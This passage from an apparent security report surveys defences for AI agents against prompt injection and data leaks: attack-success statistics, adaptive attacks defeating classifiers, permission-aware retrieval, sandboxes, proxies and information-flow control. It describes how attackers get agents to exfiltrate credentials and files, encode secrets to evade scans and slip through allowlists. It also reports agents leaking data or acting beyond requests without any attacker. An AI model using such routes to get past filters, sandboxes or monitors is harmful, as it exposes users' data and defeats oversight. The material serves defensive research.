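These rates are less impressive than they look because the attacks had only limited adaptation to the models being tested. Gray Swan's benchmark replays attacks from past competitions. Anthropic reports scores only for models that the competitors did not target, because targeted models usually do worse against attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means nobody designed the attacks to beat the model under test. GPT-Red searches for new attacks, but OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, which may be better at resisting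 GPT-Red than an unfamiliar attacker. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker combining several known techniques had a 1% success rate in Anthropic's testing, and calls this a meaningful risk.

### Small rates and repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

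1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, and the published figures show how much this matters. The last column below gives the formula's prediction from each model's single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
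| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts because scenarios differ. Attacks succeed after a few attempts in some scenarios and almost never in others, so the average success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts. For a fixed set of attacks, 63% therefore overstates the danger of a 1% success rate. It may understate the danger from an attacker who adapts or who picks the scenario where the agent is weakest.

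Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. If Opus 5's 0.2% attack success rate held for such a mailing, the attack would succeed twice on average.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Most of the defences dealt with prompt injection, but some were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content, which has little to do with data exposure.

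The study assumed an attacker who had ample computing power and could adapt the attack to each defence. Automated attackers revised their text according to the results, and more than 500 people took part in an online competition. The researchers then checked the successful attacks by hand, in case any had only exploited a flaw in the scoring.

Most defences failed more than 90% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences that mark text or repeat the user's request, where fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time. For a model that its developers had trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of four separate classifiers let through over 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful texts looked harmless, so a classifier could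 have caught them only by flagging much more innocent text. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either.

The human competitors collectively broke every scenario in a subset that the automated search also attempted, while the search broke 69% of them.

These conditions favour the attacker. In the classifier tests, the automated attacker saw the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, but someone who emails the example company may get no response at all. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken and did not try to measure how hard that would be. They also caution against comparing the rates across defences, because they followed each defence's original test. However, secrecy seems to help only a little. One defence relied on a hidden second run of the model, and attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% of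 the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. This helps the example company, since many malicious emails probably come from people who have never studied its defences.

### How developers have responded

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Its training since then resembles the one approach that Nasr and colleagues considered somewhat promising. They observed that image classifiers gained little from training on a fixed set of attacks. The classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training kept generating new attacks against the current model, and only to the types of attack used. GPT-Red supplies new attacks in this way. Astra's improvement from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks, which came from outside OpenAI,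 suggests that some of the benefit extends to unfamiliar attacks.

Anthropic adds classifiers around the model in its coding product. One inspects incoming tool results, and another blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls. Anthropic says that an attack would have to defeat both independently. Their failures should be less alike because they inspect different things, but both are probabilistic, and Littlewood and Strigini's work gives good reason to doubt full independence. VentureBeat reports that in the February figures for Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 78.6% to 57.1% over 200 attempts on the agent operating a computer.

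The 2026 results show that models have become much harder to hijack with attacks that worked on other models. These results do not refute Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers could study the defence they were attacking. A fair test of the newer claims would let skilled people study and attack a current model with all its safeguards switched on, and count the attempts they needed.

### Failures that never reach this layer

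An injection filter has nothing suspicious to flag in over-broad reads (such as the salary spreadsheet), cross-user mix-ups, or innocent questions that lead a model to recite memorised data. Exposed services and side channels bypass the filter.

Filtering helps in some cases with two other classes. It may stop an injected instruction that would lead the agent to a cloud key, but the agent can still reach the key and could come across it during ordinary work. A prompt scanner can stop an employee from sending the customer list to an outside chatbot only if the message passes through the scanner, so an employee who uses a personal phone bypasses it, even unintentionally.

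An agent may also disclose data without an attacker. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Astra's rate of data exfiltration was 4.3%, down from 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving Astra a policy on when to ask for the user's approval left the rate almost unchanged, at 4.5%. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so the figures do not estimate how often such mistakes happen in everyday use. An injection classifier would be little help with these mistakes, because the instructions that mislead the agent come from the user.

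## Experiments on controlling what an agent may read

When a filter has nothing to flag, as with the salary spreadsheet, protection depends on a rule that checks whether the person asking is allowed to read the data. Several designs apply such a rule to search, but the experiments with the most striking results mostly restricted what an agent could do rather than what it could read.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

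The assistant can open the document store as the sales manager or through a shared service account. Service accounts are popular because an administrator sets one up once and it works at night, when no user is signed in. The program that builds the search index needs such an account anyway, because it has to read every document. But if the assistant uses the same account to answer questions, it risks becoming a confused deputy.

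Some companies keep the service account and have their own code look up the user's permissions before each request. This works only if every tool includes the lookup. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes how permission checks vary among servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Some servers accept every call without checking permissions. Many check once and keep the resulting credential, which they tie to the server and the resource but not to the caller. Fewer check again when a new agent calls. If the company's document server kept such a credential after the finance director's first request, the sales manager's assistant could make the next request with it.

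A correct sign-in may not be enough if several people can message one agent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) attaches a cryptographic code to each incoming message to prove who sent it, and reports that this blocks impersonation attempts that a policy on actions alone would miss. It also keeps credentials off the agent's machine, so a hijacked agent has none to reveal.

### Checking before or after the search

Suppose the sales manager asks what the company can offer a customer at renewal, and the assistant's search normally copies the five nearest passages into the context. The eight nearest passages in the whole document store are listed below.

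| Rank | Passage | May the sales manager open it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance memo on the lowest acceptable price | No |
| 2 | Renewal clause in the signed contract | Yes |
| 3 | Legal note on a dispute with the customer | No |
| 4 | Board paper on buying the customer's business | No |
| 5 | Last year's renewal email | Yes |
| 6 | Price schedule | Yes |
| 7 | Discount policy for sales staff | Yes |
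| 8 | Notes from the last account meeting | Yes |

If the software checks permissions after the search, it retrieves the passages ranked 1 to 5, removes the three the manager may not read, and gives the model ranks 2 and 5. The answer will lack the price schedule and the discount policy, which the manager is allowed to read. If the software checks permissions first, it searches only the permitted passages and returns ranks 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes this second design, with the permitted roles stored alongside each document.

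A late check can also leak data, because anything that handles the results between the search and the check, such as a model that reorders them or a log, has already received the board paper. The number of results can also reveal that the paper exists. If the manager can see that only two passages came back, they can ask a few more questions, such as one about "plans to acquire the customer", and see whether even fewer return. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists defences that suppress such signals, which let someone infer whether a collection contains a particular text. The software could instead keep fetching passages until five permitted ones remain. That would improve the answer, but the delay would grow with the number of hidden matches.

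According to *Permit* (2026), developers often enforce access by filtering retrieved documents or by redacting sensitive fields in the final output. Redaction happens after the model has read the sensitive data, so the output can still reveal it indirectly. For example, if the model has read a finance memo, a redactor may remove the lowest price but leave a sentence saying there is room to go much lower.

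Checking permissions before the search relies on the index's copy of them, which may be days old. The company can therefore check twice, first using the index's copy to narrow the search and then looking up the current permissions for the five selected passages in the document store. Five live lookups take little work compared with one for every passage in the store. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar second check just before the content reaches the model.

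Systems that follow links between documents need more checks, because a search might start at a contract the manager is allowed to open and follow a link to the board paper. Retrieval Pivot, one of the defences in the survey, checks authorisation each time the search follows a link.

*ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to enforce role-based permissions on a synthetic set of roles and documents. It reached 85% accuracy, or about 15 wrong decisions in every 100, and the paper concludes that the method is not ready for deployment. Ordinary code that looks up a stored permission makes no such errors, although it will still apply a permission that somebody set wrongly.

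### Rows, separate indexes and labels

Document permissions are too coarse for a database in which one table holds every customer's contract. With a row-level rule, the database adds a condition to every query that limits the results to rows the user may read. If a sales manager looks after 40 of a company's 900 accounts, a request for all contracts ending this year returns only those from the manager's 40 accounts. The limit holds for any query the model writes, because the database applies it.

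The database still needs the identity of the user behind each request. Tools that share one connection often set the user's name at the start of each request. If a tool skips that step, the request may run under the previous user's name, causing a cross-user mix-up. If the model can write the command that sets the name, an injected instruction can make it set a different one.

A company that sells an assistant to other businesses can build a separate index for each customer. A faulty filter then can't return another customer's passage, because the index doesn't contain it. A routing fault can still send a query to the wrong index, and separate indexes don't control who reads what within one customer's organisation.

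Sensitivity labels can stop an assistant from using a document that its user is allowed to open. A board may be happy for a director to read an acquisition paper, for example, but not for an assistant to summarise it. If the paper is labelled "highly confidential", the assistant's software can refuse to process it. This protection depends on staff applying the labels and software enforcing them, and Microsoft 365 Copilot for a time failed to enforce them.

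### Copies that lose their permissions

An assistant constantly creates new data from existing documents. The document store restricts access to the originals, but those restrictions apply to the new data only if the software copies the permissions to it.

Suppose the assistant summarises the customer's contract together with the finance memo. Forty people may open the contract and 12 may open the memo, but only five may open both. Under Denning's rule for combining labels, only those five should read the summary. If the assistant saves it in a folder open to everyone who can read the contract, 35 people who may not open the memo can learn the lowest acceptable price. The memo's access check doesn't prevent this because it runs only when someone opens the memo itself.

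The same thing can happen with other kinds of copy:

- **Embeddings.** The search index usually stores each passage next to its embedding. If finance deletes the memo and the index keeps the entry, searches will go on finding it. Even without the text, an unusually close match tells the person searching that the company has something on the subject.
- **Caches.** To save time, a cache may store answers under the wording of the question. When the sales manager asks what the finance director asked an hour earlier, the manager gets the director's answer. The cache has to take account of the user as well, and two people should share an answer only if both may open all its sources.
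- **Memory.** The sales manager covers for a colleague in finance for a month, and the assistant makes a note of the lowest price. The store withdraws the manager's access when the month ends, but the note remains.

In all these cases the software needs a record of the documents behind each copy, so that it can check permissions on them again before using the copy. Checking only when it makes the copy would not help with the memory, because the manager had permission then. A note whose sources were not recorded is safest if it expires with the session.

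### Permissions that were already too wide

Permission-aware retrieval will still give the sales manager the salary spreadsheet, because the folder is open to all staff.

Before the company had an assistant, anyone looking for the file had to know about the folder and guess what an unhelpful file name meant. Now an employee can ask what the head of marketing earns, and the search will find the spreadsheet by its meaning. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, warns that this kind of search may bring up sensitive information that people would not have seen through traditional application permissions. It recommends that access decisions also consider the purpose of the request and any time limit on the permission, and that each decision be recorded with the query, identity, sources and reason. In this case the recorded reason would be that all staff may open the folder,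 which would show an administrator the mistake.

The lasting fix is to correct the folder's permissions. Before switching the assistant on, the company can look for widely shared files that contain salaries, passwords or contracts. If that would take too long, the company can start by letting the assistant search only folders that their owners have reviewed.

### Credentials limited to one task

Even well-maintained permissions cover everything a job might require, which is much more than a single request needs. The sales manager is allowed to open 40 customers' contracts, but the renewal question concerns one. A task-limited credential lets the assistant read only that contract and then expires.

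*AgentCap* (2026) sets out such a credential in detail. A signed token names one agent, one action, one resource and one session, and it carries an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. An agent may pass a weaker token to a helper. If the parent token permits action a on resource r, with a budget of b calls, expiry time e and d further handovers, the child token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

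Suppose the assistant holds a token that lets it read the customer's contract three times in the next ten minutes and pass that right on once. It can let a summarising agent read the contract once in the next five minutes, but the summariser can't pass the right on. The chain must end because d, the number of handovers left, falls each time. However, the conditions only compare each child token with its parent, so several helpers could each receive the full budget of three calls unless the gateway also counts their calls together.

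A credential can also remain usable after it is no longer needed. *Lingering Authority* (2026) tested PORTICO, a system for coding agents that withdraws each permission when its subtask closes. The comparison system granted permissions for the whole task. It could match PORTICO on completed work and on refusing out-of-scope requests while a subtask was open, but it left temporary permissions usable afterwards. PORTICO removed that exposure, but its agent sometimes stops with the work unfinished and has to request access again. The paper argues that this is better than finishing the task with an old permission still hidden, because people can see an incomplete task. Withdrawing a permission does not erase what the model has already read, so a file's location or contents may still be in the context.

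### Progent: a model writes the policy

A person can't write a policy for every request, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policies. The model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the task should need, including their permitted arguments. Ordinary code then blocks every call not on the list.

For the sales manager's original request, the list might at first allow only a search for emails from the customer. The email then shows which contract the assistant needs, so the model proposes an update. The difficulty is that an attacker may have written the email. Progent therefore compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that P allows. If

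A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the update only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other update needs approval, even one that swaps one permission for another. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by exact rules, makes the comparison, so persuasive wording in the email can't affect the result.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both to run the agent and to write the policies. One of their test sets, AgentDojo, has simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that tools return. Progent cut the attack success rate on this set from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another test set with ten scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

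Those results assume a careless user who approves every expansion. When a person with good security awareness reviewed the policies, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so reviewing them would take little work. A policy written from the user's request alone, and never updated, already reduced the rate to 2.5%, which may be the most useful result. The model had seen no outside text when it wrote that policy, so the attacker could not influence it.

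*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, which are easy to get wrong, and that a hostile tool result might loosen them. The solver prevents policies from being loosened silently, but it can still happen if the user approves everything. Shi and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks under those conditions, including text that asked the policy writer to permit the attacker's tool, and found that attack success increased only marginally. Nasr and colleagues' results with more persistent attackers are a reason not to treat that finding as conclusive.

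The 1.0% on AgentDojo mainly measures whether Progent stopped harmful actions after the agent had read the data, because Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. Such benchmarks may also overstate how well defences of this type work. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the benchmarks' tasks are fully specified in the user's prompt, while real agents often learn what to do from what they read. In their own tests, defences that control an agent's actions used up to three times as much computing as an unprotected agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

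### AgentBound: permissions for tools

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind phone app permissions to MCP servers. Each server declares the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user approves a particular folder or web address, and a container enforces the choice.

Language models wrote the declarations for 296 popular servers from the servers' source code. Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of these declarations to the servers' developers and report that 80.9% were correct, but 74% of the developers never replied, and the published percentages imply 17 acceptances and four rejections. In a stricter check, the models' declarations for 28 of 48 servers were identical to ones that two of the researchers wrote by hand. Most of the differences were permissions the models left out, which would break a tool rather than expose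 data.

The declarations alone offer little protection against theft. About 83% of servers asked for outgoing network access and 74% asked to read files, so at least 57% asked for both. Protection depends on which folder and address the user approves.

For the security tests, Bühler and colleagues wrote or checked the declarations by hand. In one test, a malicious server tried to steal a private key. With the network blocked, the server read the key but could not send it. Blocking the folder as well stopped it from reading the key. AgentBound stopped nine attacks that tried to go beyond their permissions. It missed one that changed the destination of a payment made through a permitted tool, and another that misused a database the server was supposed to query. The researchers measured a delay of under a millisecond per operation once a server had started. They did not measure how many ordinary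 tasks the agents completed.

### The Open Agent Passport: from 74.6% to 0%

The Open Agent Passport is a signed list of an agent's capabilities and limits. Software checks each tool call against this list before the call runs. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports that these checks reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% in a competition where members of the public tried to win prizes by persuading a bank's AI agent to transfer money. Uchibeke founded the company that ran the competition and develops the software.

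The comparison is much weaker than it sounds. The 74.6% comes from a level whose policy let the agent pay any recipient, so the check had almost nothing to refuse. The 0%, over 879 attempts, comes from a level whose policy granted no capabilities and set a spending limit of $0, so the agent could not have made a legitimate payment either. The result shows that the check enforced its policy, but not how much protection a usable policy would give.

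In a later experiment, *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 of the competitors' attacks on 14 models, with and without the check. At the levels where the policy allowed payments to named recipients, the unprotected models paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.18%. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a permitted payment. At one level, nearly all the unprotected failures came from attackers who made it look as though another tool had already verified the recipient. This tactic worked on seven of the models but could not get past the check, which ignores the conversation and compares the recipient with the list.

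Uchibeke says that the experiment is not evidence about data theft. The experiment also had no ordinary customers, so it can't show how many honest payments the check would block. Reading is probably harder to control this way. A short list is enough to determine whether a payee is acceptable, but whether the assistant should open a particular contract depends on what the sales manager just asked for.

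In systems with several agents, one agent may get another to use permissions that the first lacks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports that SEAgent addresses this problem with fixed and attribute-based rules, and tracks interactions between agents and tools in a graph. The survey also found that every enforcement system it reviewed assumes an honest policy author.

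### When the agent is entitled to the data

All these systems share the main limit of access control, which is that it doesn't stop an agent from misusing data it is allowed to read. Suppose the sales manager asks the assistant to send a customer its renewal terms, and a planted instruction makes it attach a rival customer's contract. The manager may read both contracts and may email the customer, so ordinary permissions allow every step. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs, and Bühler and colleagues acknowledge the same gap. Checking each call separately can also miss a harmful sequence of permitted calls. Stopping such misuse requires tracking the data after the agent has read it, which is the purpose of information-flow control.

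Narrower authority is still worth having because it reduces what an attacker can take. A hijacked assistant with the manager's full permissions could send any of 40 contracts, while one with a credential for only this customer's contract could misuse only that document, which the task requires. Narrower authority also limits what an agent can do by mistake, without an attacker. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and found no access-control paper in the survey that dealt with such actions.

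The benefit shrinks as tasks get broader. If the manager asks for a comparison of all 40 contracts, the assistant needs all 40, and even a precise policy protects none of them from misuse. Narrow permissions also interrupt people. Rashidi describes a review of 290 reports of agent misuse in which users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. Users who tire of the requests may grant access to everything, so a policy that allows slightly too much can protect more data than a perfect one that users turn off.

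## Experiments on confining the agent's process and network

A user can set a boundary in advance and let an agent work freely inside it, instead of approving its actions one at a time. The boundary applies whatever causes an action, whether an attacker's text, a careless request or the model's own mistake. Anthropic supports several kinds of boundary for its coding agent, Claude Code, from a sandbox around each command to a separate virtual machine.

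### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A program can open files and network connections only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. An operating-system sandbox gives the kernel a list of what one program may do, and the kernel blocks everything else. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read files, can write only inside the project folder, and have no network access by default. Because reading is allowed, a command may still be able to read a key stored elsewhere on the computer. A process outside the sandbox also determines whether each command is sandboxed, so a persuasive injection or a careless click can lead it to run a command without the sandbox.

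A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the containers on one machine normally share its kernel. When Claude writes and runs code in Anthropic's chat service, it does so in a gVisor container, which adds a layer between the program and the shared kernel. The container is on Anthropic's servers, so the code can neither damage the user's computer nor work on the files there. The container's files last for one session. Incidents in Rashidi's survey illustrate that container isolation can fail when administrators misconfigure it or leave it unpatched.

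A virtual machine has its own kernel. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop. The code can access a folder that the user selects and Claude's settings folder, but nothing else on the computer. Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It later moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. Local tool servers now also run outside, so the virtual machine does not confine them.

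Each of these designs can restrict which files the agent sees. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. A read-only folder protects files from damage but not from exposure, because the agent can still read them and send their contents elsewhere. If the sales manager's assistant needs one contract, it is safest to let the assistant see only that contract.

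In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier had nothing unusual to flag, since the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would stop such an attack.

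### Controlling where data can go

A sandbox can shut off the network completely, but most agents need some access. The usual design sends all traffic through a proxy, an ordinary program that checks each destination against an allowlist. It also blocks direct connections, because the proxy can't check traffic that goes around it.

An outside report to Anthropic showed that this check can miss data sent to an attacker's account on an approved service. Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service because the product can't run without it. A malicious file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on its allowlist.

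Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as permission to use every function the destination offers. It added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Other companies can copy this fix only if their proxy can read the traffic and recognise their own accounts.

A credential broker addresses a different risk, that the agent will leak a key. The agent sends the broker a request without the key. The broker checks it, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the result. Cowork applies part of this idea by keeping the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and giving the virtual machine a token with limited rights for one session.

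As with aiAuthZ, a hijacked agent has no key to reveal, but it can still send the broker requests that use the key. If the broker accepts every well-formed request, it becomes a confused deputy. The example company's broker would therefore need to limit which customer records the assistant may request, as well as store the database password safely.

### Keeping an agent's tools apart

Many assistants load the descriptions and results of all their apps into one context, where text from one app can affect how the model uses another. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app its own model and memory. A central hub sends the user's request to the right app, and apps can exchange data only through the hub and with the user's permission.

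Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on this design and on an ordinary assistant with the same features, using GPT-4 for both. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% produced a permission request, always with a warning that the request might be malicious. An attack could then succeed only if the user ignored the warning. They did not measure how often users would do so, so the result is best read as a drop in the success rate from 20.2% to somewhere between zero and 7.6%.

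Isolation also prevented an exposure that involved no attacker. In one test, a user gave medical details to an app that books doctors' appointments and later asked to book a flight. The ordinary assistant passed those details to the flight-booking app, whose description included a vague request for personal information. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first. When the user refused, the app received none of the stored details, and the user had to enter the ones it needed.

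In tests, IsolateGPT completed tasks correctly as often as the ordinary assistant. Its extra steps added less than 30% to the running time for 75.73% of queries.

### Checking a browser's web requests

Browser agents need another approach because they work by clicking and typing. A click at a given point on the screen might open an email or delete it, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish between the two. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the web requests that result from the clicks.

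One design requires each website to have a map that links its requests to actions, such as viewing a shopping cart or placing an order. Before a task starts, a language model selects permissions from a prepared list. The model receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the permissions, so a malicious web page can't influence the selection. The user confirms the choice, and a browser extension then blocks requests that the permissions don't cover. In tests on shopping, travel and software sites, each of three models selected the right permissions for more than 94% of the tasks of each type.

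Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's security on GitLab, a service where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. The user's task required reading and commenting on a reported problem. Scripts simulated a completely hijacked agent and attempted 12 attacks, including the theft of access tokens, and ceLLMate blocked all of them. Each attack needed an action that the permissions ruled out, so the test confirms that enforcement worked but doesn't cover misuse of a permitted action. For example, a hijacked agent with permission to comment could publish private data in a comment, because ceLLMate does not inspect the text of comments.

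Page navigation took 7.25% longer with 100 entries in ceLLMate's map and 15% longer with 300. Writing and maintaining the map is probably a greater burden than this delay. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and someone has to update such a map when the site changes. If a map is incomplete or wrong, users may be no better protected than without ceLLMate. The extension also does not check WebSocket connections, which many sites use for live updates.

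### Lists of forbidden commands

Coding agents often run shell commands on a user's computer, and many sort those commands into three groups. Commands on an allowlist run automatically, commands on a denylist are forbidden, and a person or a model decides on the rest. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 denylists that programmers had published on GitHub for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode.

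Researchers identified the file operations that each list of blocked commands was meant to prevent, such as reading or deleting certain files. A language model then proposed other commands with the same effect, and software ran each one in a sandbox to confirm the result. A list counted as fragile if it missed at least one command that worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of file operation. A list would have needed 217 more commands on average to block file reading completely.

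Chen and Lin consider these figures a minimum, because the model would not have generated every command. They tested only file operations, so the figures do not measure how often a denylist would let an agent send data over the network. A fragile denylist may still stop an agent that makes an ordinary mistake, but it offers much less protection against a deliberate attacker, who needs only one gap. Searching for gaps is cheap, since the entire evaluation took three hours and $25 of model use.

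Less familiar commands and commands with several uses were more likely to be missing from the lists. Authors may have left out the commands with several uses because their agents need them for harmless work.

An allowlist follows Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, and set notation shows how much less its author has to know. Let H be the set of all harmful commands on a computer, D the commands on a denylist, and A the commands on an allowlist. The denylist blocks every harmful command only if

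H ⊆ D,

so its author has to know all of them, including any that arrive with the next software update. The allowlist blocks every harmful command if

A ∩ H = ∅,

which means that no command on it is harmful, so its author has to examine only the commands on the list. But even a short allowlist can fail if a familiar command does something its author did not expect.

### Checking the object behind a name

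In *Names Are Not Objects* (October 2026), Commey attributes many attacks on coding agents to checks that approve a name when the effect depends on the object the name leads to. A harmless-looking file name may point to a file of passwords, and an approved program may behave differently when it reads a different configuration file.

Commey's ZTAC system keeps the agent in a sandbox whose only connection is to a broker. The agent can't open even its own project files directly. For each request, the broker finds the actual file, program or network destination, applies the rules to that object, and checks that it is still the same object when the broker acts on it. Any program the broker starts runs in a second sandbox, with rules derived from the same policy. When a request needs human approval, that approval covers only that request on that object, works once and expires after ten minutes.

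Commey tested ZTAC and several simpler designs against 74 scripted attacks, assuming the attacker already controlled the agent. The tests also included 46 single operations and seven longer workflows from ordinary programming.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for review | Operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
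| Allowlist and a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC's broker, with no sandbox around the agent | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

The command sandbox resembles those in current products, though Commey did not test those products. It failed partly because it did not enclose the agent's own process and partly because programs inside it could read files anywhere. It also failed against all eight attacks that left a file in the project for another tool to run later. It confined the command that wrote the file, but a programmer's editor would open the file outside the sandbox.

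The broker also needed a sandbox around the agent. Without one, all ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded, because its checks had no effect on actions that never reached it. This result illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked.

Commey designed both the attacks and the defence and tested them on one small project, so the two successes in 74 do not estimate how often ZTAC would fail in use. While building the tests, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of which were confusions between names and objects. The comparison is better evidence that the simpler designs have gaps than that ZTAC has almost none.

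ZTAC's restrictions also stopped legitimate work. The three failed workflows were routine programming tasks involving a build that starts other programs, a separate environment for Python packages, and a common shortcut for saving changes to the project's history. The delays were small by comparison, at 4 milliseconds for the simplest request and between 8.5 and 18.4 milliseconds for the programs Commey measured.

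### Approvals and upkeep

ZTAC requested approval eight times in the 46 operations. When Commey removed the approval step and let the sensitive requests run, 18 more attacks succeeded, so a reviewer who approves everything could undo much of the protection.

Claude Code's early design relied heavily on such reviewers. It asked users before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network, and they approved about 93% of the requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless. But Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupted the agent more often.

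Adding the operating-system sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. Anthropic has also introduced a mode in which a classifier makes many of the permission decisions. It catches about 83% of the actions in which Claude goes beyond what the user wanted.

Approving each action is a poor fit for office workers, since many can't judge what a typed command will do. Anthropic recommends that administrators set a fixed boundary for such users, which somebody then has to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. If the example company's customer moves its documents to a new website, the assistant can't reach them until an administrator adds the address. If nobody removes the old address, the assistant can still connect to a site it no longer needs.

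Strong isolation can also hinder a company's security team. The software that normally checks employees' computers for attacks can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these logs do not replace live monitoring.

### When a permitted request carries the wrong data

Containment, like access control, can't distinguish a malicious request from a legitimate one sent the same way, because a sandbox has no record of which text led to a request. If a malicious email makes the assistant send a customer a rival's contract, that request comes from the same process, goes to the same address and uses the same credential as the request the manager wanted.

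ceLLMate checks whether a request is permitted but not whether untrusted text caused it, a limit that Meng and colleagues accept. The two attacks that defeated ZTAC used a permitted destination. In both, the agent changed the form of a secret before sending it, and a scan for known patterns missed it. A stricter scan might have caught these two attempts, but an agent can encode information in too many ways for a scan to cover them all.

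Commey suggests two remedies. The first follows Willison's advice and would remove the assistant's access to either the contracts or outside communication. The second, information-flow control, would let the assistant keep both, as long as the software can still identify information from a contract after the model has rewritten it.

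## Experiments on tracking data through an agent

A permission check ends when the assistant opens a contract, and an egress allowlist checks only where a request is going. With information-flow control, software attaches the contract's permissions to its text, copies them to anything the model produces from that text, and checks them again before the data leaves the system.

Tracking data through a model is difficult because nobody can reliably tell which words in its context influenced its output. Denning's cautious rule, which gives every output the labels of everything in the context, would block too many later actions. Recent designs avoid this problem by keeping outside text away from the model that decides what to do.

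### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into one language model that plans and another that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan and tracks the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes the two tags that CaMeL puts on each value. One records where the value came from, and the other records who may read it.

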